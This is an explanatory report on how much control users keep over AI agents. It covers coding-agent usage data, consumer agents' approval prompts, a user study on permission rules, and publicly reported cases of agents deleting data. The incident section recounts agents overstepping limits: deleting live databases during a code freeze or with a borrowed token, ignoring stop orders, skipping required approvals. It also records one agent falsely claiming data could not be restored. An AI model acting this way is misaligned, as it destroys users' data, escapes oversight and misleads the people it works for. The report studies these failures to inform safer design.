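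Some decisions are hard to classify as planning or execution. In the newsletter example, the user decides to remove the feature, and the agent decides which files to edit. Deleting the subscriber table could count as execution, because the agent chose to run the command, or as planning, because it settles whether removing the feature includes destroying its data. A user who never thought about the table could believe they had made every planning decision.

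It is also unclear whether Claude or the user should get credit for a decision when Claude proposes several approaches and the user picks one. Offering such a choice is the most common reason Claude Code stops to ask. Anthropic says its classifiers agreed with a strong reference model on the majority of sessions, which leaves room for considerable error. The 70% and 20% figures are therefore rough, but they are far enough apart that users probably keep much more control over planning than over execution.

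#### Expertise and the amount of work per prompt

Claude also rated each user's expertise in the task at hand on a five-point scale. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert when specifying the exact rules for a reconciliation script. The rating depends on how precisely users give directions, what they ask Claude to verify, and whether they tend to correct Claude or Claude tends to correct them.

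| | Novice | More expert users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions per prompt | About 5 | About 12 (experts) |
| Words of output per prompt | About 600 | About 3,200 (experts) |
| Sessions with verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| Troubled sessions that still reach verified success | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Troubled sessions abandoned with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

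Experts' prompts lead to more actions partly because experts do different work. After Anthropic adjusted for the kind and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions per prompt. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 1.4 times as many actions (1.09⁴), compared with 2.4 times before the adjustment.

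The ratings also overlap with the outcomes. Precise directions raise a user's rating, and they probably also let Claude do more before it needs an answer. Asking Claude to verify its work can raise the rating too, and passing tests is one of Anthropic's signals of verified success. So the table doesn't show that subject knowledge causes all of the improvement, although it's easy to see how it would help.

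More actions per prompt don't necessarily mean that the user has given up control, and neither do longer turns. The accountant who specifies every rule has made the important decisions in advance, and the agent can take many actions to carry them out. But Claude also takes more actions when users leave the planning to it. It averaged about 16 per turn when it made over 80% of the planning decisions, compared with about eight when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions.

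The work users delegate is also changing. Between October 2025 and April 2026, fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of sessions, while operating software (such as deploying programs, configuring systems and running data pipelines) rose from 14% to 21%. Leaving execution to the agent is riskier when operating software than when editing code, because a bad command can affect a live system that Claude Code's file snapshots can't restore.

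## Agents for email, shopping and the browser

Agents that handle email or shopping act on live systems in almost every task, and restoring a file snapshot can't recall a sent message or cancel an order. The companies that make these agents have mostly designed them to ask for approval before such actions, and in some cases users can't turn these requests off. Claude Code users, by contrast, can turn off nearly all of them. An agent's autonomy in everyday tasks therefore depends more on the company and less on the user than it does in coding.

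### Confirmation in the first products

OpenAI released Operator, which works in a browser, in January 2025. OpenAI sorted actions by how much harm they could do and how easily they could be reversed, according to its *Operator System Card*. Operator could look for a pair of shoes by itself but needed explicit confirmation to buy them, send an email or delete a calendar event. The NZ Herald reported that on banking sites and other highly sensitive pages, Operator stopped working unless the user actively supervised the browser window. It was also supposed to decline some tasks, such as filling out a job application. Unlike any of Claude Code's permission modes, the rule for banking sites required the user's attention as well as permission.

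OpenAI had reason to be careful with Operator. Sherwood News reports that in a test of 100 sample tasks, it made a consequential mistake 13% of the time, such as emailing the wrong person or setting the wrong date for a medication reminder. OpenAI said its safeguards cut the error rate by about 90%. That would leave a rate of about 1.3%, so a person who delegated five tasks a day would still see such a mistake about every two weeks.

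Operator's confirmations weren't reliable. In February 2025, it spent $31 on a dozen eggs for Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* columnist, without asking first. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and that the company was examining why it "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". This can happen when the model has to judge whether an action needs confirmation. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the surrounding program holds a command back regardless of the model's judgement. A user's instruction to ask first also depends on the model to follow it. One safety researcher gave her agent such an instruction, but it began deleting her inbox anyway.

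Futurism complained that confirmations undercut the idea of an agent acting on the user's behalf, because the user can't walk away. The complaint resembles Gwern's argument about delay, but it is weaker for shopping than for coding. An agent might click through 40 pages to find and order a pair of shoes, but only the last click spends money, so one prompt per purchase adds little work.

OpenAI kept much the same rules for ChatGPT agent, which it introduced in July 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) lists buying the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four as an example task. PC Gamer's *OpenAI just launched its new ChatGPT agent* reports that OpenAI trained the agent to get permission before actions with real-world consequences, such as purchases, and to require active supervision for sending emails. According to AARP, it was also supposed to refuse bank transfers. OpenAI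 has since withdrawn the product, and its help page, *ChatGPT agent*, directs users to newer ones.

### Five commercial agents in mid-2026

Companies' descriptions of their own rules don't show how their products behave, so Michael and Roesner tested agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. They set up test accounts, gave each agent access to a Gmail account or a folder where possible, and requested the same kinds of tasks under every available setting. Claude Cowork, in the table, is Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work.

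| Agent | What the user could set | Whether the user could waive approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, ordinary chat | Whether to approve each action that needed permission | No |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nothing for its remote browser | There was no approval setting to change |
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Yes |
| Claude Cowork | Access to a folder, including permission to delete files | Yes, by granting access once per session |
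| Codex | Manual approval or automated review | Yes, but only for all tools in the session at once |

The two versions of ChatGPT were at opposite extremes in how they handled permission. In ordinary chat, users had to approve every action that needed permission and couldn't grant approval in advance. In agent mode, ChatGPT opened Gmail without the permission it needed elsewhere. OpenAI also said that agent mode asked before purchases. Both can be true, because the company could train the model to ask without letting users control when it did.

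The Claude chatbot did not always ask for approval when "Needs approval" was selected. It created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed that it had marked the request as needing no approval. Claude's stated reason was that the user's request implied permission. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. An unsent draft does little harm, but the only stricter option was to block the tool entirely. Michael and Roesner also found no way within the Claude Cowork app to withdraw a folder permission from an old session, so anyone who reopened the session also restored the access.

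Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 research proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions. Twelve try to reduce the work of specifying permissions, for example by accepting rules in ordinary language or by predicting what the user would allow. Twelve, some of which are also in the first group, enforce permissions without relying on an AI's judgement, but only three of those do it by asking the user to decide while the agent works. So researchers have mostly looked for ways to ask users less, whereas four of the five commercial agents still asked at least some of the time. The commercial agents do better at letting users change their decisions later, which only six of the proposals clearly allow.

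These findings cover late May and early June 2026, before OpenAI and Meta released the personal agents that now bring this kind of delegation to millions of people.

### Muse and Dots

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent with a free tier, in the United States on 8 September 2026. *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Muse had passed 11 million users in the US and Canada by early November. Someone who set up an account and tried it once may count as a user, so the figure doesn't show how many people regularly delegate tasks to it.

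OpenAI's equivalent is called Dots. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings and arranging travel among its uses. OpenAI first offered Dots on its more expensive plans. It extended Dots to the $20-a-month Plus plan on 2 December (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*).

#### What Muse asks

Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says Muse will check with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. A second agent, Sentinel, runs separately and controls Muse's access to the internet. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Unlike Operator, Muse therefore doesn't have to trigger the approval request itself, though Sentinel could presumably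 make mistakes too.

Users of Meta's Muse can't waive the approval for purchases. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), which draws on Meta's British announcements, reports that each purchase needs a separate approval even if the user has connected the shop and saved a card. One payment option creates a virtual card that works only for the approved purchase. The card limits what the agent can do with an approval, but it doesn't protect a user who approves an order without noticing a mistake, such as the wrong shoe size.

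Users can grant other permissions for a particular task, service or period, and Muse then carries out lower-risk actions of that kind without asking again. Meta executives told Axios that Muse doesn't ask about every small action partly to avoid approval fatigue. For email, users choose whether Muse can only read their messages or also send them. Meta doesn't make clear in its launch announcement whether users who allow sending still get a prompt for each message.

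Matt Robb, a seller in Toronto, gave Meta's Muse standing permission to reply to messages on Facebook Marketplace, and in late September it arranged for a buyer to collect a keyboard from his building. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that Robb was away and had expected another request for approval before any visit. The buyer waited about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard. Robb had approved a type of action without foreseeing everything it could include, like a programmer who allows every command beginning with `python`.

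#### What Dots ask

OpenAI's agents can pay through ChatGPT Wallet, which launched on 13 November for US Pro subscribers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), every purchase requires a security check. The user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and confirms with a fingerprint or face scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). The scan identifies who approved the purchase, but that person may not have read the order. OpenAI expects users to delegate more of the purchasing over time, so the requirement to check every purchase may not last.

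The scan applies to payments. For other actions, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives an example in which a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks earlier is now $300 cheaper. The dot checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

In the television example, the user never asked for a refund. OpenAI advertises that Dots find ways to help "before you ask", and Muse also makes suggestions unprompted and keeps working after the user closes the app. Users of these agents still approve the most consequential steps, but they stop watching the work and let the agent choose some of the goals. Many programmers, by contrast, have removed the approval prompts but still make most of the planning decisions. When the agent proposes the task, the approval prompt may be the first time the user considers whether they want it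 done, so reading the prompt matters more.

### An experiment with people outside software

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan tested how well people judge an agent's requests. Yan recruited US residents through an online testing service in August 2026, excluded anyone who worked in the software industry and paid each participant $10 for about 11 minutes. After exclusions, 113 participants remained.

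Everyone supervised the same simulated agent through a day of email, a trip to the airport and some travel planning. The agent attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for what the user had requested, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning that they went beyond the request, such as buying a $25 lounge pass. Yan compared three ways of handling permission:

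- **A prompt for every action.** Participants allowed or denied all 18.
- **Automated review plus prompts.** Before the study, a model had judged each action against the user's request. It let eight run without asking and referred the other ten to the participant.
- **Standing rules.** Participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, which were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

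| | Prompt for every action | Automated review plus prompts | Standing rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time spent | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s, including setting the rules |

Participants with standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than those prompted for every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The gap between standing rules and automated review was about 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan had also expected standing rules to save time and to match people's stated preferences better, but found no reliable evidence of either.

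Participants who were prompted for every action denied about 60% of the overreaching actions but only about 6% of the necessary ones.

#### Asking first and then approving

The standing rules did poorly mainly because they settled so little. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 overreach actions in this group (seven for each of 35 people), "never" blocked 31, "allow" let 15 through and "ask" returned 199 to the participant. Participants then approved 133 of those 199, or 67%. Approval was higher in this group for every one of the seven actions, including these three:

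| Overreach action | Prompt for every action | Automated review plus prompts | Standing rules, when set to "ask" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% approved | 84% | 100% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

Part of this difference comes from who got the prompts. Someone who set private information to "never" didn't get a prompt about bank transactions, so the participants who did get one were more permissive. But this can't explain the whole difference. Of all 245 actions in the group that wrote rules, including those that didn't lead to a prompt, 60% went ahead, compared with 40% in the group that got a prompt for everything. The experiment doesn't show why, but participants who wrote rules may have relaxed because they felt the agent was already under control. All three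 groups reported feeling in control, so that feeling is a poor guide to how much protection people have.

Choosing "ask" was often sensible because the categories were broad. A person who sets spending to "never" can't get the airport ride, but "allow" also lets the agent buy the lounge pass. The "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions. For private information, "never" would have blocked two overreach actions and nothing useful, but 23 of the 35 participants, who couldn't have known what the agent would try, chose "ask".

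The result for automated review is also discouraging. In this experiment, it didn't improve on asking participants about every action, even though the model referred all seven overreach actions to them. Participants knew that the assistant would ask only when it was unsure whether an action fitted the request, so each prompt was itself a warning. Seven of the ten prompts concerned overreach, and participants approved those seven actions 46% of the time.

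#### Whether approving was a mistake

Approving an action that nobody requested can be a reasonable choice. A traveller may welcome a call to the airport, and some participants may have decided that $12 was a fair price for travel insurance. The call accounts for 30 of the 96 approvals in the group prompted for every action. Without it, that group's blocking rate would rise from about 60% to 68%.

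Other approvals look more like mistakes, because they went against what participants had said minutes earlier. Before the simulated day, Yan described examples of overreach actions and asked whether the assistant should do them automatically, ask first or never do them. People in the standing-rules group later got prompts about 56 overreach actions of a kind they had said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24. Of the 35 participants, 17 approved at least one such action, though some may have reconsidered once they saw the details.

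#### How far the results can be trusted

The groups were small, the work has a single author, and assignment to groups was only partly random. Yan first assigned people at random, which left 16 in the standing-rules group after exclusions, then recruited 19 more for that group alone. The later recruits don't seem to have produced the result, since the standing-rules group also did 25 points worse than the group prompted for every action when only people assigned at random were counted (95% confidence interval 10 to 40).

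The random sample's three groups were uneven, though, with 34, 44 and 16 people. If participants were equally likely to be assigned to each group, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, and Yan doesn't explain it. If people gave up more often when they had to write rules first, those who finished may have differed from the other two groups. They might have been more careful, because impatient participants would have been more likely to leave, but the bias could also run the other way.

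The other main limitation is that participants had nothing at stake. The bank account and private messages were part of a fictional day, and participants might guard their own more closely. They might also want more from an agent whose suggestions were tailored to them.

### Why they refused more than the coding testers

Anthropic's coding testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, but this doesn't mean people outside the software industry are more careful than programmers. Yan's participants had at most 18 prompts to answer, seven of them about overreach, and wording such as "Read your private messages" makes the consequence clearer than a shell command does. Yan also told participants that their job was to make decisions, like someone supervising a new assistant, whereas the testers had a coding task to finish.

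The overreach was also milder than a clearly dangerous command. This should have made people refuse less often, since a mistaken approval might cost $12. But the overreach was easy to recognise, because people knew they hadn't asked for a lounge pass. The experiment is therefore probably a favourable case for per-action approval, yet people still approved about 40% of the overreach.

Conditions would be worse with a real personal agent. Its user might answer a few prompts a day for months, nearly all for things they want, and often while doing something else. Plain wording and the small number of prompts would still help, but the user would gradually expect less trouble and would probably refuse less often as a result.

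### The missing usage data

No company seems to have published how often users of a consumer agent approve, refuse or waive its confirmation prompts. Meta gives no such figures in its launch announcement for Muse, and the adoption numbers only measure how many people use an agent. The closest evidence comes from programmers, who use different products and can usually turn the confirmation prompts off.

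Only 7% of the rules Yan's participants wrote were "allow", while about half of active Claude Code users on the command line have at least one allow rule for shell commands. The figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts rules and the second counts people. Yan's participants also chose their rules before seeing any prompts, whereas Claude Code suggests rules after repeated approvals. People who start out preferring "ask" could change their minds after dozens of requests to send routine replies.

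The companies could measure how much autonomy users grant these agents, since Muse keeps a record of everything it has done and ChatGPT Wallet runs a check at every purchase. The most useful figures would be the share of proposed purchases that users refuse and the share of users who have granted a standing permission to send messages, broken down by how long they have used the agent. A low refusal rate would be ambiguous, as it is for Claude Code. The share of approved orders that users cancel within the hour would be more informative, since users probably didn't read many of those orders properly.

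## Reported cases of agents destroying data

Usage records show how often people approve an agent's actions, but rarely what happens when an agent does something harmful and nobody stops it. Most evidence of this comes from users who publicly described losing files, emails or a database. The table lists eight cases that drew attention between July 2025 and October 2026.

| Case | What the user had asked for | Loss | Recovery | Who reported it |
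| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replit's agent, July 2025 | Help building an app, then no further changes | A live business database | The database | The user; Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion |
| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | Reorganise a folder | All but one of the files | None reported | The user, who published a log |
| Google Antigravity, November 2025 | Build a photo-sorting program | The contents of a drive | Most files, from the user's own backup | The user; Google said it was investigating |
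| OpenClaw, February 2026 | Suggest which emails to delete | Hundreds of emails | Unclear | The user |
| Cursor at PocketOS, April 2026 | A routine task in a test environment | A live database and its recent backups | All of the data, about two days later | The founder and the hosting company |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Rework some pages of a website | 22 database tables | Most of the data | The user, on Reddit |
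| Claude Code, September 2026 | Repair data-analysis software | 48,218 files and their version history | Not the version history | The user, in a Reddit post since deleted |
| A Swedish television series, October 2026 | Unknown | The finished edit | The raw footage survived | Unnamed sources; the broadcaster says no AI was involved |

Only the Antigravity and Opus 5 accounts clearly show that the user had let the agent run commands without asking. The permission mode is unknown in several of the others. Other failures are easier to establish, such as an instruction that no software enforced or an access token that permitted far more than the task required.

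### Instructions that nothing enforced

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want to an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was using it to build an app without a developer. After nine days and more than 100 hours of work, the agent deleted the app's database, which held 1,206 records of executives and about 1,200 company profiles.

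Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters, and SFist (2025) mentions a further instruction to show every proposed change before making it. But Replit had no setting that could enforce a freeze. It also had no planning-only mode, so the agent could alter the app even during a conversation about it. Replit used one database for both testing and live data, which SaaStr hadn't realised, so the agent needed no extra credentials to do the damage.

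A permission prompt before each database change would probably have prevented the deletion. Lemkin had given eleven warnings, so he was probably paying attention, and any request to change the database during a freeze would have looked wrong. However, the prompt would have had to state the effect in plain language, and Lemkin would have had to answer many prompts over 100 hours.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that it couldn't roll back the deletion, and SaaStr says this false claim nearly prevented the recovery. The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback feature. A user who relies on the agent's account of the damage can therefore give up on data that still exists.

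An unenforced instruction also failed for Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab. In February 2026, she asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her Mac mini, to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. Her request ended with "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that OpenClaw had to compact the conversation, replacing earlier text with a shorter version to make room. Yue says the shorter version left out her instruction.

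A screenshot of the conversation shows that Yue asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 p.m., told it not to do that at 6:01, and had ordered it to stop twice more by 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one labelled as a "nuclear option" for old emails. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and ended the processes there. By then it had removed hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The command in the screenshot moved emails to the trash, where people can usually retrieve them, but it isn't clear how many Yue got back.

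Yue's case is probably the best argument for a permission prompt that the surrounding program enforces. She objected as soon as she saw what was happening, so she would almost certainly have refused the first deletion, and compaction can't erase a check that isn't part of the conversation. Her explanation isn't certain, though. She had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but said she might have missed one. An enforced prompt would have held the command for her approval whichever was the cause.

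### An access token broader than the task

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the credentials there didn't match, and the agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting provider. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single request. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

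Jer Crane, the founder, had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could delete anything. He complains that Railway tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, partly contradicts this by describing tokens that cover only one project or one environment. But Abdelwahab admits that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious and gave this token access to the whole account.

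A narrower token might not have saved the database. Abdelwahab describes no limit that restricts a token to one kind of action, such as managing domains. If PocketOS needed the token to manage its live service's domains, even a token limited to one environment would have had to cover the live environment, which contained the volume.

Crane doesn't say which approval mode Cursor was in or whether anyone saw the request before it ran. He criticises Railway for not requiring confirmation. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API, which the agent used, deleted volumes immediately. If Cursor had asked first, the prompt would have shown a request containing `volumeDelete`. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, so a user who read the prompt carefully would probably have refused. The agent's search for a token would have been harder to catch, since coding agents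 often read files without asking.

PocketOS also had written rules. The agent later quoted one that banned destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, unless the user requested them. The request to Railway wasn't a git command, so the rule as quoted didn't cover the deletion. Whoever writes such a rule has to foresee what the agent might do, and nothing enforces the rule if the model doesn't follow it.

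Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full. Railway keeps separate disaster backups, and the deletion had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable.

#### Similar incidents at Anthropic

A month before the PocketOS deletion, Anthropic described much the same behaviour in agents used by its own staff. In one example adapted from its internal incident log, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. In another, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of development in a code project). The agent deleted branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

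The log also includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster and another that attempted migrations, which change a database's structure, on a production database. Uploading the token exposed it but didn't destroy anything, and Anthropic says only that the migrations were attempted. Anthropic doesn't report which permission modes the agents used, what was lost or whether anyone restored the branches.

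Anthropic calls an action overeager when the agent understands the goal but does more than the user would approve. It distinguishes this from an honest mistake, in which the agent misjudges what an action will affect. The PocketOS deletion seems to involve both. Using a token from an unrelated file was overeager, and the agent later wrote that it had guessed, wrongly, that the deletion would affect only the staging environment.

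Step-by-step approval works better against overeager actions than against honest mistakes. A user can recognise an overeager action by comparing it with the request. If the agent has mistaken a live volume for a test one, the user may make the same mistake, especially when the approval prompt identifies the volume only by a string of letters and digits.

### Prompts switched off

In November 2025, the month Google released its coding agent Antigravity, a user known as Tassos M. was using it to build a program to sort photos into folders by rating. To clear the project's temporary files, the agent ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`, which deletes everything on the D: drive without asking for confirmation. According to Notebookcheck, Tassos was using Turbo mode, in which Antigravity runs commands without asking the user first.

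The deletion bypassed the Recycle Bin, and Tassos largely failed to recover the files, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433*. But Slashdot's *Google's Vibe Coding Platform Deletes Entire Drive* (2025) reports that most of the lost files were also on another drive. When Tassos asked the agent whether he had ever given it permission to delete the drive, it said he had not. He hadn't asked for the deletion, but by choosing Turbo mode he had allowed commands of every kind in advance.

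Step-by-step approval would have had a good chance of preventing this, because the command was short and targeted the whole drive, while the task called for clearing one folder. A user who didn't know Windows commands could still have missed the error.

In December 2025, Claude Code deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. Willison (2025) quotes the command from the agent's own diagnosis: `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three items are project folders, but `~/` is the user's entire home directory. Someone who skimmed the prompt would probably have mistaken the command for an ordinary clean-up.

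### Commands that look harmless

In the July 2026 case, a developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and allowed it to run commands and fix problems by itself. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, retells the developer's Reddit post. The deletion took several steps:

1. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command from the database toolkit Prisma that compares two versions of a database's structure.
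2. For this comparison, Prisma uses a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that it empties before rebuilding the structure there.
3. The agent gave the address of the live database as the shadow.
4. Prisma emptied the live database and began rebuilding it from an outdated set of instructions.

All 22 tables lost their contents, including user accounts, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared altogether because the outdated instructions didn't mention them. The agent stopped to check for damage and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. Backups and copies elsewhere held most of the data, but the developer had to rebuild the site.

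The developer had let the agent run commands without approval, but requiring approval might not have prevented the loss, because a command that compares two database structures sounds safe. The only sign of danger was an address after one of its options, and a reader would have had to know that Prisma empties whatever database is at that address. Giving the agent a separate test database, or read-only access to the live one, would have prevented the loss even if nobody understood the command.

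In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to rename a folder and move its contents into a new one. Gupta described himself as a "curious product manager" and not a developer in a post quoted by Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*. The command to create the new folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked. Its moves then overwrote all but one of the files, according to the AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* page. Windows probably treated the missing folder's name as a new file name, so each file replaced the one before it.

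It isn't clear whether Gupta approved the moves, but approving them would have been reasonable, because he had asked the agent to move the files. The moves went ahead without a check that the new folder existed.

In September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code to repair software for analysing historical stock-options data, which included rebuilding a test environment. The environment contained Windows junctions, which are links that make a folder stored elsewhere appear to be inside the current one. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders, followed them into the live project and deleted files there. The deletion also damaged the project's version history beyond recovery. An approval prompt that named only the test folder would have looked correct to the developer.

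Watching the agent would not have saved every file either. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, it deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, or about 468 per second. At a steady pace, a user who took eight seconds to notice and react would have lost about 3,700. Other users notice much later. In an OpenAI forum thread, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user who lost about 700 GB after asking Codex to remove unneeded files from a project says they realised it was deleting the C: drive only when error messages appeared.

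Code can look correct on the screen and still delete the wrong files. Gizmochina (2026) describes a script that Codex wrote to remove temporary Python folders. The path in the script was correct, but a misused backslash made Windows read it as the root of the drive, and the script wiped the user's F: drive. To catch the error, a reviewer would have had to know how two Windows command-line programs differ in interpreting quotation marks.

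In 31 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, users approved commands without seeing what the commands would do. None of the eight cases in the table clearly fits this description. Users who approved the command may be less inclined to publish the story, since they would have to admit their own part in it.

A careful person who read an approval prompt before every action would probably have prevented the losses at Replit and PocketOS and those of Yue and Tassos, which are four of the seven cases that clearly involve an agent. In the other three, the prompt would have shown an ordinary-looking command. Real users would probably have prevented fewer than four, since Anthropic's testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands.

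### How far incident reports can be trusted

The television case may not have involved an agent. On 14 October 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*, citing unnamed sources, reported that a production company had given an AI agent access to the server holding the finished edit of *The Challenge Sverige*, and that the agent had deleted the edit. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but said it knew nothing about AI being involved, according to Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*.

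TV4 then investigated and found that a person had deleted the edit by mistake and that a backup had failed (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). The editors have to cut the season again from the raw footage, and TV4 has postponed the launch to 2027. TV4 isn't neutral and doesn't seem to have published its evidence, but a named broadcaster's investigation is better evidence than anonymous sources. The case therefore shouldn't count as an agent's mistake unless new evidence emerges.

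A day after the denial, Tom's Hardware published *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The headline still attributed the deletion to an agent, although the text mentioned TV4's finding. The text also speculated about what the agent's job on the server might have been.

#### Whose account it is

Some of the seven other cases are easier to verify than others. PocketOS is among the best documented because the customer and the hosting company both published accounts that agree on the exact request that deleted the volume. Replit's chief executive confirmed Lemkin's main claim. Gupta posted what he presented as the full record of his conversation with Gemini CLI. By contrast, the only source for the story of the 48,218 files is a Reddit post that its author has since deleted. SC Media UK's article is based on TechRadar's, so it adds no independent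 confirmation.

Several accounts also rely on what the agent wrote afterwards. Crane published the Cursor agent's explanation as a confession, and the Replit agent wrote that it had "panicked". But when asked why it did something, a language model generates a plausible answer that may not describe the actual cause. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises skepticism about such details. The record of commands is better evidence, although in the PocketOS case it shows only what the agent deleted, not why.

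Retellings of these incidents also introduce errors. Windows Central writes that Replit's agent deleted a company's code base, but it deleted a database. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, says that Anthropic operates Cursor, which is another company's product. Organisations that collect incidents can also disagree about a basic fact. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, says that the agent deleted hundreds of Yue's emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it attempted to delete emails, and cites a single news article. Counts of entries in such databases therefore reflect press coverage, including its mistakes.

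#### Which cases become known

People mostly hear about the dramatic cases. Fortune (2026) describes Yue as the most talked about person at Meta for one day in February, but an office worker who lost the same emails would hardly have made the news. A developer who loses an afternoon's work and restores it from a backup has little to report. Deletions that users prevented are even less visible. Anthropic has collected 52 real overeager actions from its employees' sessions, and it found some of them because an employee had refused the action. These refusals are evidence that requiring user approval can work, but they don't produce incident reports.

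Incident reports also don't show how often agents destroy data, because nobody knows how many sessions the reports come from. If a million people each ran five sessions a week and one session in a million ended in a serious loss, there would be 260 losses a year. At one in ten million, there would be 26. A handful of famous cases in 16 months is compatible with both rates, and with much higher ones if most victims never post about their losses.

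The lack of a denominator also makes it hard to compare permission modes. Users had turned approval off in 28% of the 290 file reports, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that started in bypass mode. This similarity doesn't show that turning approval off adds almost no risk, because the two figures come from different groups of users and the reports may not always state the mode. Some people who turn approval off work in disposable environments, where a deletion isn't worth reporting.

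There is also no baseline for how often people destroy data by accident when doing the same work by hand, so researchers can't tell whether agents are worse. People accidentally deleted live databases long before coding agents existed, and TV4 blames a person for the loss of its season.

One well-documented deletion is enough to show that a model can ignore a code freeze or use a token meant for something else. Measuring how often agents go beyond a request requires controlled tests and usage data.

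### What users and vendors changed afterwards

The companies mostly changed the systems that agents act on, without adding more prompts for users. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". Within 72 hours, he announced that Replit would separate test databases from live ones and keep the agent to the test database by default. Replit also announced easier restoration, a planning-only mode and agent access to the company's documentation, to make the agent less likely to misinform users about rollbacks. SaaStr thinks the separation would have prevented its loss but doubts that any of these changes truly enforces a code freeze.

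Railway extended its 48-hour undo period to deletions made through its API and now delays deleting backups too. It also plans to make each token's scope clearer. An undo period works even when nobody reads the prompt, but somebody has to notice the loss within two days. Crane, of PocketOS, contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, but an undo period would not help a side project that nobody opens for a week.

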